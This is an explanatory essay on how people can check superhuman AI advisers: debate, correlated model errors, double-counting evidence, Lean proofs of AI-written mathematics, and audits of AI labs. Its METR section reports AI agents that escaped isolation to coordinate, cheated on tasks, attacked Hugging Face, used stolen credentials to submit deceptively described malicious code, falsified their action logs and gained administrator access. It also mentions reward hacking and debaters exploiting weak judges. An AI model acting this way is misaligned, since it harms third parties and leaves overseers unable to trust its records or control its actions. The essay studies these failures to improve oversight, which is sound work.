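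*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes two 2024 experiments that suggested the judge's access to the evidence matters. Khan and colleagues again hid the source text from the judge. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. Kenton and colleagues gave the debaters no more access to the evidence than the judge had, and debate did not consistently beat judges who answered the questions on their own. Debate may therefore have helped earlier judges mainly by showing them passages they could not otherwise read.

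### Results from 2025 and 2026

In their own experiments, Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgments on ten technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read the arguments and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, played both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words. Neither debater had a text that the judge couldn't see.

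In the debate group, the share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be due to chance.

This is better evidence that debate can correct people's mistakes than that it works better than a single adviser. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, the groups probably had about 92 and 80 people, few enough that chance could easily explain the difference between their final scores of 57.6% and 48.8%. Even after the debate, judges were wrong 42% of the time.

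Combining several judges' votes after a debate improved results. When Carro and colleagues weighted the votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the question after the debate did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges in the same study. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Google's much smaller Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. An organisation that replaced the human judge with a cheap model could therefore get worse decisions with debate than without it.

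*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such differences. In the study, one AI system, the proposer, solved a programming or logic problem, and another, the critic, said whether it agreed. A weaker AI judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The critic did not have to oppose an answer it thought was right, as debaters with assigned sides sometimes must.

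Debate improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of the five combinations of models tested, compared with hearing only the proposer. The scores give equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted. In the other two combinations, debate made no significant difference.

In the successful combinations, but not in the others, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just noting them. Where debate failed, the judge did much less of its own checking once a critic joined. A second adviser can thus encourage rubber-stamping if the decider assumes that the two advisers have already checked each other. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues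 note that the pattern might not hold where answers are harder to verify.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference in these tests, and a single independent critique provided most of the benefit. A busy official might therefore gain more from one good objection than from a long exchange.

Debate may still be a safer choice when nobody knows whether the adviser is honest. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested AI judges on claims about Covid and climate and found that a single adviser brought larger gains than debate when it argued for the truth and larger losses when it did not. Debate gave steadier results, especially for the weaker judge.

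Researchers have also started using debate for training, as the original proposal intended. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of this. In one, by Wells and colleagues, training against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, by Kenton and colleagues, debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a system earns high scores without doing the task as intended.

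### Errors that neither side can find

The premise that lies are easy to refute can fail when an argument is very long. Suppose a dishonest debater gives a 1,000-step proof with one wrong step. The honest debater can tell that the conclusion is false but cannot find the faulty step, so it has nothing specific to show the judge. If the judge checks 20 steps at random, she has a 2% chance of finding the error. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

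Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2025 called prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator says how likely each is to be true, so it can express doubt without identifying the error. If it thinks each of 1,000 unrelated steps is 99.9% likely to be correct, the chance that they all are is only

0.999^1000 = 0.37

The judge then has a reason to doubt the conclusion. But a sound proof of the same length would also get 37% if the estimator were just as unsure about every step, so the estimates must be good enough to tell a sound proof from a flawed one. Elasky and colleagues did not test this form of debate, and they used code and logic problems whose answers a computer could check.

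### Two advisers with the same blind spot

A second adviser cannot correct a mistake that it also makes. This is a serious problem for language models, which often learn from similar data. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models on thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

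Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but using models from different companies did not fully solve the problem, because more accurate models made more similar errors even when their developers and basic designs differed. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrated less accurate models, because it marked their answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes.

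When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can fail even if one of them is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so in many cases the majority outvoted a model that had the correct answer. A judge who could recognise the better argument might do better than the vote, but only if she were willing to side with a lone dissenter.

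Some of the agreement between models may come from faults in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models answered incorrectly. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and the paper attributes some of this agreement to a flawed test.

These studies measure how often models choose the same answer when both are wrong. They do not measure how likely a second model is to err when the first does, which matters more to a person who wants a second opinion before deciding. Suppose two advisers answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. If the second errs in 60% of the cases where the first does, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% of cases.

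| | Independent errors | Second errs in 60% of the first one's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 86% |
| They disagree | 18% | 8% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 6% |
| Chance that an answer they agree on is wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |

In the second case the advisers disagree less often, which could make them look more reliable. A decider who settled every disagreement correctly would still make six times as many mistakes as with independent advisers. She would also trust their agreement too much if she thought only 1.2% of the answers they agreed on were wrong.

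Assigning the advisers to opposite sides guarantees that they disagree, but they can still share a blind spot. If both have learned the same false rule of law, the one told to argue for the correct rule may not know the cases that support it.

Using different models can also help a group of AI judges. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate they had read. Discussion raised average accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the panels drew on five different models. When all seven judges were copies of one model, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance.

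### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect means treating overlapping advice as if each piece were independent. A person who reads the same rumour in three newspapers may become more confident each time, even if all three got it from one source. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Enke and Zimmermann showing that people make this mistake systematically.

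Suppose an AI adviser reports a positive result from a forensic test that is 80% accurate. As in the courtroom example, this raises the judge's probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.63. A second adviser reads the same result and also reports it. This gives her no new evidence, so the probability should stay at 0.63. If she treats it as a second test, she will calculate

(0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.87

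If the law required her to be 80% sure, she would now convict on evidence that falls well short of that. A dishonest adviser could exploit her mistake by passing one piece of evidence through several AI systems.

Amin and colleagues model a person who combines an AI system's advice with her own knowledge and double counts what the two have in common. If they overlap little, the advice helps her. If they overlap moderately, a weak AI makes her decisions worse because double counting harms them more than the little she learns improves them, but a strong enough AI can still help. If they overlap a great deal, either she or the AI would do better alone, so helping her is never the best use of the AI.

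This is a theoretical result, and it assumes that she doesn't learn to correct for the overlap. She could reduce the problem by asking each adviser for its sources and counting a test only once if two advisers rely on it.

### An adviser who plans for the second opinion

A second source can change what the first adviser says. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) study an adviser whose client might also consult her AI assistant. The adviser doesn't know whether she will, but he can often predict what the assistant would say by asking the same system. He then exaggerates his recommendation in the opposite direction from the assistant's expected advice.

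Suppose a client is deciding how much to invest each month. She thinks £80 is right, and her assistant would agree, but her bank wants her to invest £100. She gives her own view and the bank's advice equal weight, and her assistant's advice twice as much weight as either. If she doesn't consult the assistant, she averages her own figure and the bank's, so the bank can get her to invest £100 by recommending £120.

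Now suppose there is a 50% chance that she consults the assistant. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, the bank's best recommendation is

r + (r − μ)/a + Δ(r − s)

where r is the bank's target of £100, μ is the client's initial view of £80 and s is the assistant's recommendation of £80. The number a is the weight she gives the bank relative to her own view, here 1. The first two terms give the £120 the bank would recommend if she had no assistant. Δ measures how strongly the bank counteracts the assistant:

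Δ = (1 + 1/a) × pt / ((1 − p)(1 + t)² + p)

Here p is the probability that she consults the assistant, and t is the assistant's weight divided by the combined weight of her own view and the bank's. With p = 0.5 and t = 2/(1 + 1) = 1, Δ is 0.4, so the bank recommends 100 + 20 + 8 = £128. She invests £92 if she consults the assistant and £104 if she doesn't. The possibility of a second opinion therefore leaves her further from £80 when she doesn't seek one.

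If the bank knew that she always consulted the assistant, it would recommend £160. She would then invest

(80 + 160 + 2 × 80)/4 = £100

and the bank would get exactly what it wanted. The assistant's advice has not changed, but it no longer protects her. In this example, the bank ends up furthest from its target on average, by its own measure of loss, if she consults the assistant two-thirds of the time.

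In the model, the client averages the recommendations without asking why the bank's is so high. Many people would become suspicious if their bank suggested £160 when everyone else said £80. Exaggeration can also serve the client. If £100 really were best for her, the bank's exaggeration would correct the assistant's mistake.

Liu and Sinchaisri tested a simple version of this helpful kind in an online forecasting game with 69 participants. They shifted the official adviser's forecast to offset the error in a personal AI's forecast, assuming that participants would give the two equal weight and ignore their own first forecast. This reduced the average error but did not eliminate it. In rounds with both sources, participants gave about a third of the weight to their own first forecast. The researchers wrote all the recommendations in advance, so the game did not test how real AI advisers would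 respond to each other.

The bank can offset the assistant's advice only to the extent that it can predict it. If the advice also reflected facts about the client that the bank didn't know, such as a debt she planned to repay, that part of the advice would still influence her decision. Asking a randomly chosen assistant would also make the advice harder to predict, but it would mostly add noise unless the assistants differed for good reasons.

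## Who checks the checker: AI-written proofs and AI laboratories

A client who asks an AI assistant about her bank's advice has to decide whether to trust the assistant. If she checks the assistant with another system, she has to decide whether to trust that one too. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman traces this problem to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The problem gets harder when an AI system gives advice that no human expert could have produced, because the client can't turn to a better-informed person either.

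### The regress of verification

The regress of verification is the problem that each source used to check an adviser needs checking in its turn. As an argument against human control, it runs as follows:

1. The decider cannot tell whether a superhuman adviser is right by examining its advice herself.
2. Any source that could tell is also beyond her judgment, or depends on AI systems like the one it checks.
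3. She may rely on a source only after she has checked it.
4. Every check therefore needs another check, and she never has good grounds for relying on the advice.

The opening premise is too broad, because an answer can be hard to find but easy to check. Few people could quickly say which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to 8,051, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them to check. The premise is more plausible for long arguments and for predictions about events that have not happened yet.

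Premise 2 does not account for simple checkers. Someone who knows no meteorology can use a thermometer to show that a superhuman forecaster got tomorrow's temperature wrong. The reading settles only whether that one forecast was right, not how good the forecaster is in general.

Premise 3 requires more than people ever have. We believe what we see without first testing our eyesight. Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, hold that we may also believe what other people tell us unless we have reason not to. Goldman points out that this principle doesn't help when two experts contradict each other, since nobody can believe both. It is also little help to a client who knows that her bank earns more if she follows its advice.

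An imperfect check can still be useful. Suppose 10% of an adviser's answers are wrong and each checker catches 80% of the errors that reach it. One check leaves 2% of the answers wrong, two leave 0.4% and three leave 0.08%, so a short chain may be enough. But AI systems often share errors, and a mistake that no similar system can recognise will pass any number of these checks, so the decider needs a different kind of check to catch it.

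### What a novice can still use

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records. He wrote about human experts, and some of this evidence is much weaker when the experts are AI systems.

A novice who can check an argument's premises and see that they support its conclusion can accept the conclusion on its merits. Otherwise, she may still notice that one expert answers every objection while another leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise, but he warns that speed and polish can mislead, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too. A language model answers almost any objection quickly and fluently, whether or not it is right. An AI adviser's arguments are therefore useful mainly when the decider, or a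 tool she can trust, can check them step by step.

Agreement from a second expert helps only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Let H be the claim, X the event that the first expert believes it, and Y the event that the second does. In Goldman's analysis, their agreement multiplies the odds that H is true by

[P(X given H) / P(X given not-H)] × [P(Y given X and H) / P(Y given X and not-H)]

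Suppose the first expert believes 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so the first fraction is 0.9/0.3 = 3. A novice who began at even odds should now be 75% confident. If the second expert follows the first 80% of the time whether the claim is true or false, the second fraction is 0.8/0.8 = 1, and the novice should stay at 75%. If the second expert agrees with 90% of the first's true beliefs and only 60% of the false ones, the second fraction is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and the novice's confidence should rise to 82%.

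The philosopher David Coady replies that this principle fails in some cases (Coady, in *When experts disagree*). One reason is that a follower may have chosen her leader well. If an AI system compared ten advisers' past results and copied the adviser with the best record, its agreement would be evidence about that adviser, though not new evidence about the claim. The novice would still need to know that the system had made this comparison.

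Experts grant credentials to certify that someone has mastered their field. For an AI system, the nearest equivalents are test scores and the name of the company that built it. A score applies only to the version that was tested, and the company's name mostly draws attention to the system's work. Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, said he would probably have deleted some of OpenAI's AI-written manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

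An adviser's interests are often easier to discover than its competence. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may have funded the more promising drugs, but it is still reasonable for a reader to take the gap into account. Someone who gets advice from an AI can usually learn who sells the system and what the seller gains, but it is much harder to learn what aims training has given the model.

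Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Only an astronomer can judge today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can tell when a repair has worked. A novice can therefore discover, without becoming an expert, that a person who is repeatedly right about such things must know something the novice does not.

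AI systems are in some ways well suited to being judged by their track records, because they can answer thousands of questions in a day. But an update can make the record out of date, and success on questions with known answers may not carry over to questions whose answers are unknown. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that judging the experts, instead of the issue, won't reliably lead novices to better-justified beliefs. That worry is fair for a juror who hears two unfamiliar experts once, but it is less convincing when people keep checking the experts' answers against outcomes.

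### 722 manuscripts and a small program

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts covered 372 groups of related results. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of these groups and solutions to special cases for another 27% (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). No single mathematician could judge work across so many fields. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026).

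About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a Lean proof only if each step follows, by fixed logical rules, from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that the reader then has to trust the checker instead of whoever produced the proof.

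The regress largely stops at the kernel because it is much simpler than the system it checks. It can reject a false step in any of the proofs, even though it could never have found them. It is short enough for specialists to read in full, it applies the same rules to every proof, and anyone can rerun it on another computer or write a second checker to compare.

It doesn't matter that an AI system also wrote the formal proof, because the Lean kernel would reject a file containing a false step. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten earlier results, and thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company as saying that the same model had translated its own arguments into Lean. If the model had instead written an ordinary referee's report on those arguments, that would be a serious conflict of interest.

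The kernel could still have a bug, and a model rewarded for passing the check might find it. Mathematicians should run the check on a computer that the model cannot reach and make sure the file adds no assumptions that make the theorem easier to prove. Lean also lets an author skip an unfinished step by writing "sorry", so a file can look complete when it is not. Quartz (2026) reported that the ten August proofs contained no such gaps.

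### What a person must still read

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file. Someone who knows the subject has to read that statement, and the definitions it uses, to confirm that it is the one mathematicians care about.

A proof can be valid without proving anything of interest. For example, a file might contain a proof that some famous conjecture holds for every number both greater than 5 and less than 3. No such numbers exist, so the claim is true and the kernel would accept the proof. In a real file, the contradiction could be spread over several technical conditions and be much harder to see.

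Definitions can go wrong more quietly. One of the October manuscripts reportedly claims that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, never equals zero where the real part of its input is above 7/8. Textbooks often introduce the function as the sum

1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ...

but this sum settles on a value only when the real part of s is above 1. Between 7/8 and 1, where the new claim matters, mathematicians use an extended definition. A Lean file that used the sum alone would not be about the right function in that region.

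This reading is far easier than checking the proof, since a statement and its definitions may take up a page or two while the argument takes up hundreds. But a person has to do it. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, so even the results with a Lean proof were not yet fully checked.

### The results without a formal proof

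The other 58%, roughly 216 of the 372, depend on ordinary human review. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction from that manuscript. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi points out that none of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics.

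Accounts differ about who found the error. OpenAI credits its internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae, relying on *Scientific American*, reports that experts detected it. Who found it affects how far to trust the remaining manuscripts, because it bears on how well the company's own review works.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is weak evidence that the rest are correct, because experts had not read them all. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered only seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, Infobae reports. Even by late November, only about 42% of the main results had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

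In February 2026, OpenAI published its AI-written attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research problems. It acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. One answer that first seemed right turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The number of failures affects how much readers should trust the model's unformalised proofs, and readers can't work it out from the proofs themselves. Suppose a model correctly solves 300 of 4,000 problems, and on each of the other 3,700 it has a 2% chance of producing a wrong proof that passes the company's review. On average, the company would publish 374 proofs, and 74 of them, or 20%, would be wrong. If the model had tried only 700 problems and solved the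 same 300, just eight wrong proofs would have passed review, fewer than 3% of those published.

A Lean proof removes this worry, because a correct proof remains correct however many attempts failed. Readers also don't need to trust the company's choice of results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it considered significant, and that the independent advisory group it had consulted did not endorse them. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

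### Claims that no proof checker can settle

Lean cannot show that a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found existing solutions in the literature (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. Similarly, Scientific American reports that the key step in one of the August 2026 results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

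A formal proof also cannot show how a result came about. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of the October results came from a single prompt given to a single AI agent. Sutherland noted that outsiders cannot verify such claims until they have the model. Leech and colleagues say the prompts are available for only ten of the proofs.

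This gap is minor for mathematics, since the theorem is true either way. But a regulator who wants to know how capable the model is needs to know how the proof was produced, because a system that solves a famous problem from one prompt in a few hours is very different from one that needs a team of researchers to guide it.

### A laboratory's evidence about its own models

An AI company deciding whether to train or release a model needs to know what the model can do and how it will behave. Nobody has turned "this model will not deceive its users" into a theorem that Lean could check, so companies rely on tests, records and expert judgment. Their own models increasingly help produce all three.

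Anthropic's automation index, published in September 2026, measures how far AI has taken over the company's own research, and Anthropic's own models do the rating. The index could rise because AI systems are doing more of the work or because newer models give more generous ratings. If the true share stays at 10%, but an older model rates it at 5% and its successor at 15%, the index will triple although the share hasn't changed. Anthropic could test for this by having one model rate the work from both periods and having people rate a random sample. An outsider would need access to Anthropic's records to do the same.

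An outside investigation provides better-documented evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking skills, and some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that should have been isolated found a way to leave each other messages and looked for ways to cheat. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. They describe their work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

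OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators and supplied the data. It could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR could say if it thought an omission was important. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. These records were useful for studying the attack but poor for learning how many agents had stayed out of it. OpenAI later added 1,196 records, which it had found by searching for agents that used the main message board.

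The investigators could therefore look further, but mostly by asking. They could not question the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They did find a good way to test whether their records were complete, which was to draw 100 messages at random from the board and look for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the records covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity. The test compared two sets of data from OpenAI, so it could not have exposed an omission that affected both. METR saw no sign that OpenAI had removed anything from the agents' records.

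A check can end the regress only if the system being checked cannot tamper with it, and the agents were another possible source of false evidence. They had worked out how to make a record show a different command from the one they ran, and about 7% of the records contained such changes, all apparently small experiments. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents also had administrator access to the system that stored it. METR thought it unlikely that they had significantly altered the messages but could not rule it out.

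### Investigators who need AI to read the evidence

Most of the agents' records were many millions of tokens long. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models process, and a million of them is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read. Even if each of the 1,300 or so records had been only a million tokens long, one person would have needed more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

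The investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol instead. Their analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. GPT-5.6 Sol itself accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. It wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis, more than the investigators could fully check.

The investigators caught some of the AI analyst's mistakes, including a figure that left out a large amount of data and nonexistent differences between two datasets. The AI also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description, and the AI's first analysis did not clearly call this deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second analysis, the AI suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR noticed no outright lies but was not confident that it would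 have detected them.

This is close to what premise 2 of the regress describes. The investigators still learned a great deal that did not depend on trusting GPT-5.6 Sol's judgment, because they could read the most important passages themselves. Their weakest conclusions concern what they did not find, because a person cannot check an AI system's claim that millions of other words contain nothing worse than the passages it quoted without reading them all.

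| Evidence | Who chose the data? | Who could look further? | Which AI tools did the checkers rely on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A result with a Lean proof | OpenAI chose which results to publish | Anyone, by running the check again | None |
| A result without one | OpenAI | Anyone with enough expertise | None necessarily |
| Anthropic's automation index | Anthropic | Outsiders would need Anthropic's records | Anthropic's own models |
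| METR's investigation | OpenAI, partly in response to requests | The investigators, with OpenAI's agreement | GPT-5.6 Sol |

The investigation also had a narrow purpose and did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work, or whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere. Those are the questions a company most needs to answer before it trains or releases another model. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a fuller investigation that included the root causes could take weeks or months.

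### Embedded evaluators and audit laws

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded outside evaluators, who work inside a company instead of visiting after an incident. An evaluator who is there every week can learn which records exist before she asks for them. METR's experience suggests that this would help, because its two return visits greatly changed and deepened its findings. But an embedded evaluator would not be independent if the company could still decide what she saw and published.

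Investigators who need a company's invitation have reasons to be polite about it. METR took no payment for the investigation, but its work depends on good relations with AI companies. It says it considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some decisions during drafting and editing. METR stands by its conclusions, but this is the kind of interest Goldman would want a novice to know about.

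An audit law can remove some of this pressure by giving auditors a right to enter the company. The auditors would need to choose the period and the records themselves, pursue evidence beyond the original questions, and publish their conclusions without the company's approval to do much better than METR could. The law would also have to settle who selects and pays them, because a company that can replace its auditor every year has some of the influence that drug companies may have over the researchers they fund.

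Even with legal powers, auditors could not read millions of pages themselves, so they would probably still use AI tools. They should at least avoid relying only on a model from the company under investigation. They could also test the tools by planting deceptions and checking whether the tools find them.

### Where checking can stop

Formal proof, forecasts that come true, physical measurement and small trials can all end a chain of checks without another expert's judgment. They settle different questions, and some take too long for the decision at hand.

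| Stopping point | What it can settle | What a person must still judge | When the answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Whether a conclusion follows from stated definitions and assumptions | Whether the statement is the right one | Once somebody has written the proof in a formal language |
| Forecasts | How often an adviser is right about questions of one kind | Whether the next question is of the same kind | After the events |
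| Physical measurement | Whether something is there now | Whether the instrument detects what matters | Often within seconds or minutes |
| Small trial | What happens on a small scale | Whether the full scale will be different | After days, months or years |

Formal proof can be quick. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that, according to the company, its model took 88 hours to find the argument and 17 more to formalise and verify it. But very few decisions by officials, doctors or officers depend on a mathematical statement.

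Forecasts and trials are more widely useful, though they are poor at ruling out rare disasters. If a system fails once in 100 uses, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 uses is

0.99^300 = 0.049

so 300 successes in a row are good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To show in the same way that it is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 successes. If a single failure could kill thousands of people, no responsible tester would run those trials in the real world, and a simulation is only as good as its assumptions.

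Small trials can also miss problems that appear only on a large scale. The agents in the Hugging Face incident cooperated because OpenAI was running tens of thousands of them at once on a shared system. A trial with one agent could have shown that it was willing to cheat, but not that hundreds of agents would divide up the work and pass on each other's discoveries.

Some mistaken decisions can't be discovered in time to correct them. An official who refuses an asylum claim may never find out whether the claimant was in danger, or may find out only because someone has harmed him. A president deciding whether to retaliate can check for missiles with radar, but can't test beforehand whether retaliating would end the war or make it worse. A company that lets anyone download a model can't take it back after discovering a fault. Letting AI systems design their successors would be a similar decision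 if the consequences appeared only after people could no longer follow the work.

Sometimes the decision-maker can postpone the irreversible step until there is an answer. A company can first offer a model through its own servers, where it can still switch the model off, and increase the number of users gradually. An asylum authority can postpone removal while someone checks a disputed document. Delay has drawbacks, and a rival or an enemy may act in the meantime.

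### Does trust need an endless chain?

Many philosophers would reject the regress at premise 3. They hold that a belief can be justified because it comes from a reliable source, even if the believer has not checked that source. People had good reason to trust their eyes long before anyone understood how eyes work. Mizrahi applies a similar standard to experts, holding that their opinions count as evidence only if they are significantly more likely than novices to be right. This standard would allow a decider to follow an AI's advice that she cannot understand, as long as the AI really is more reliable than she is.

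Goldman shows how she might find out without an endless chain of checks. The chain can end with results that anyone can judge, such as whether an eclipse arrived when predicted or a repaired machine works. If a few experts have proved themselves through such results, it is reasonable to give some trust to the people they train and recommend. For AI, a tool that found most of the planted deceptions in an audit could earn some trust in the same way.

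This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can be justified in following superhuman advice, but it is less reassuring about control. The AI system in the heart-sound trial was reliable at first, and few of the doctors noticed when that changed. Someone who trusts an adviser only because it has been reliable needs to know when it no longer is, and the adviser's own reports are a poor way to find out. Someone else has to keep comparing its advice with what happened, and start a new record whenever the company updates the model.
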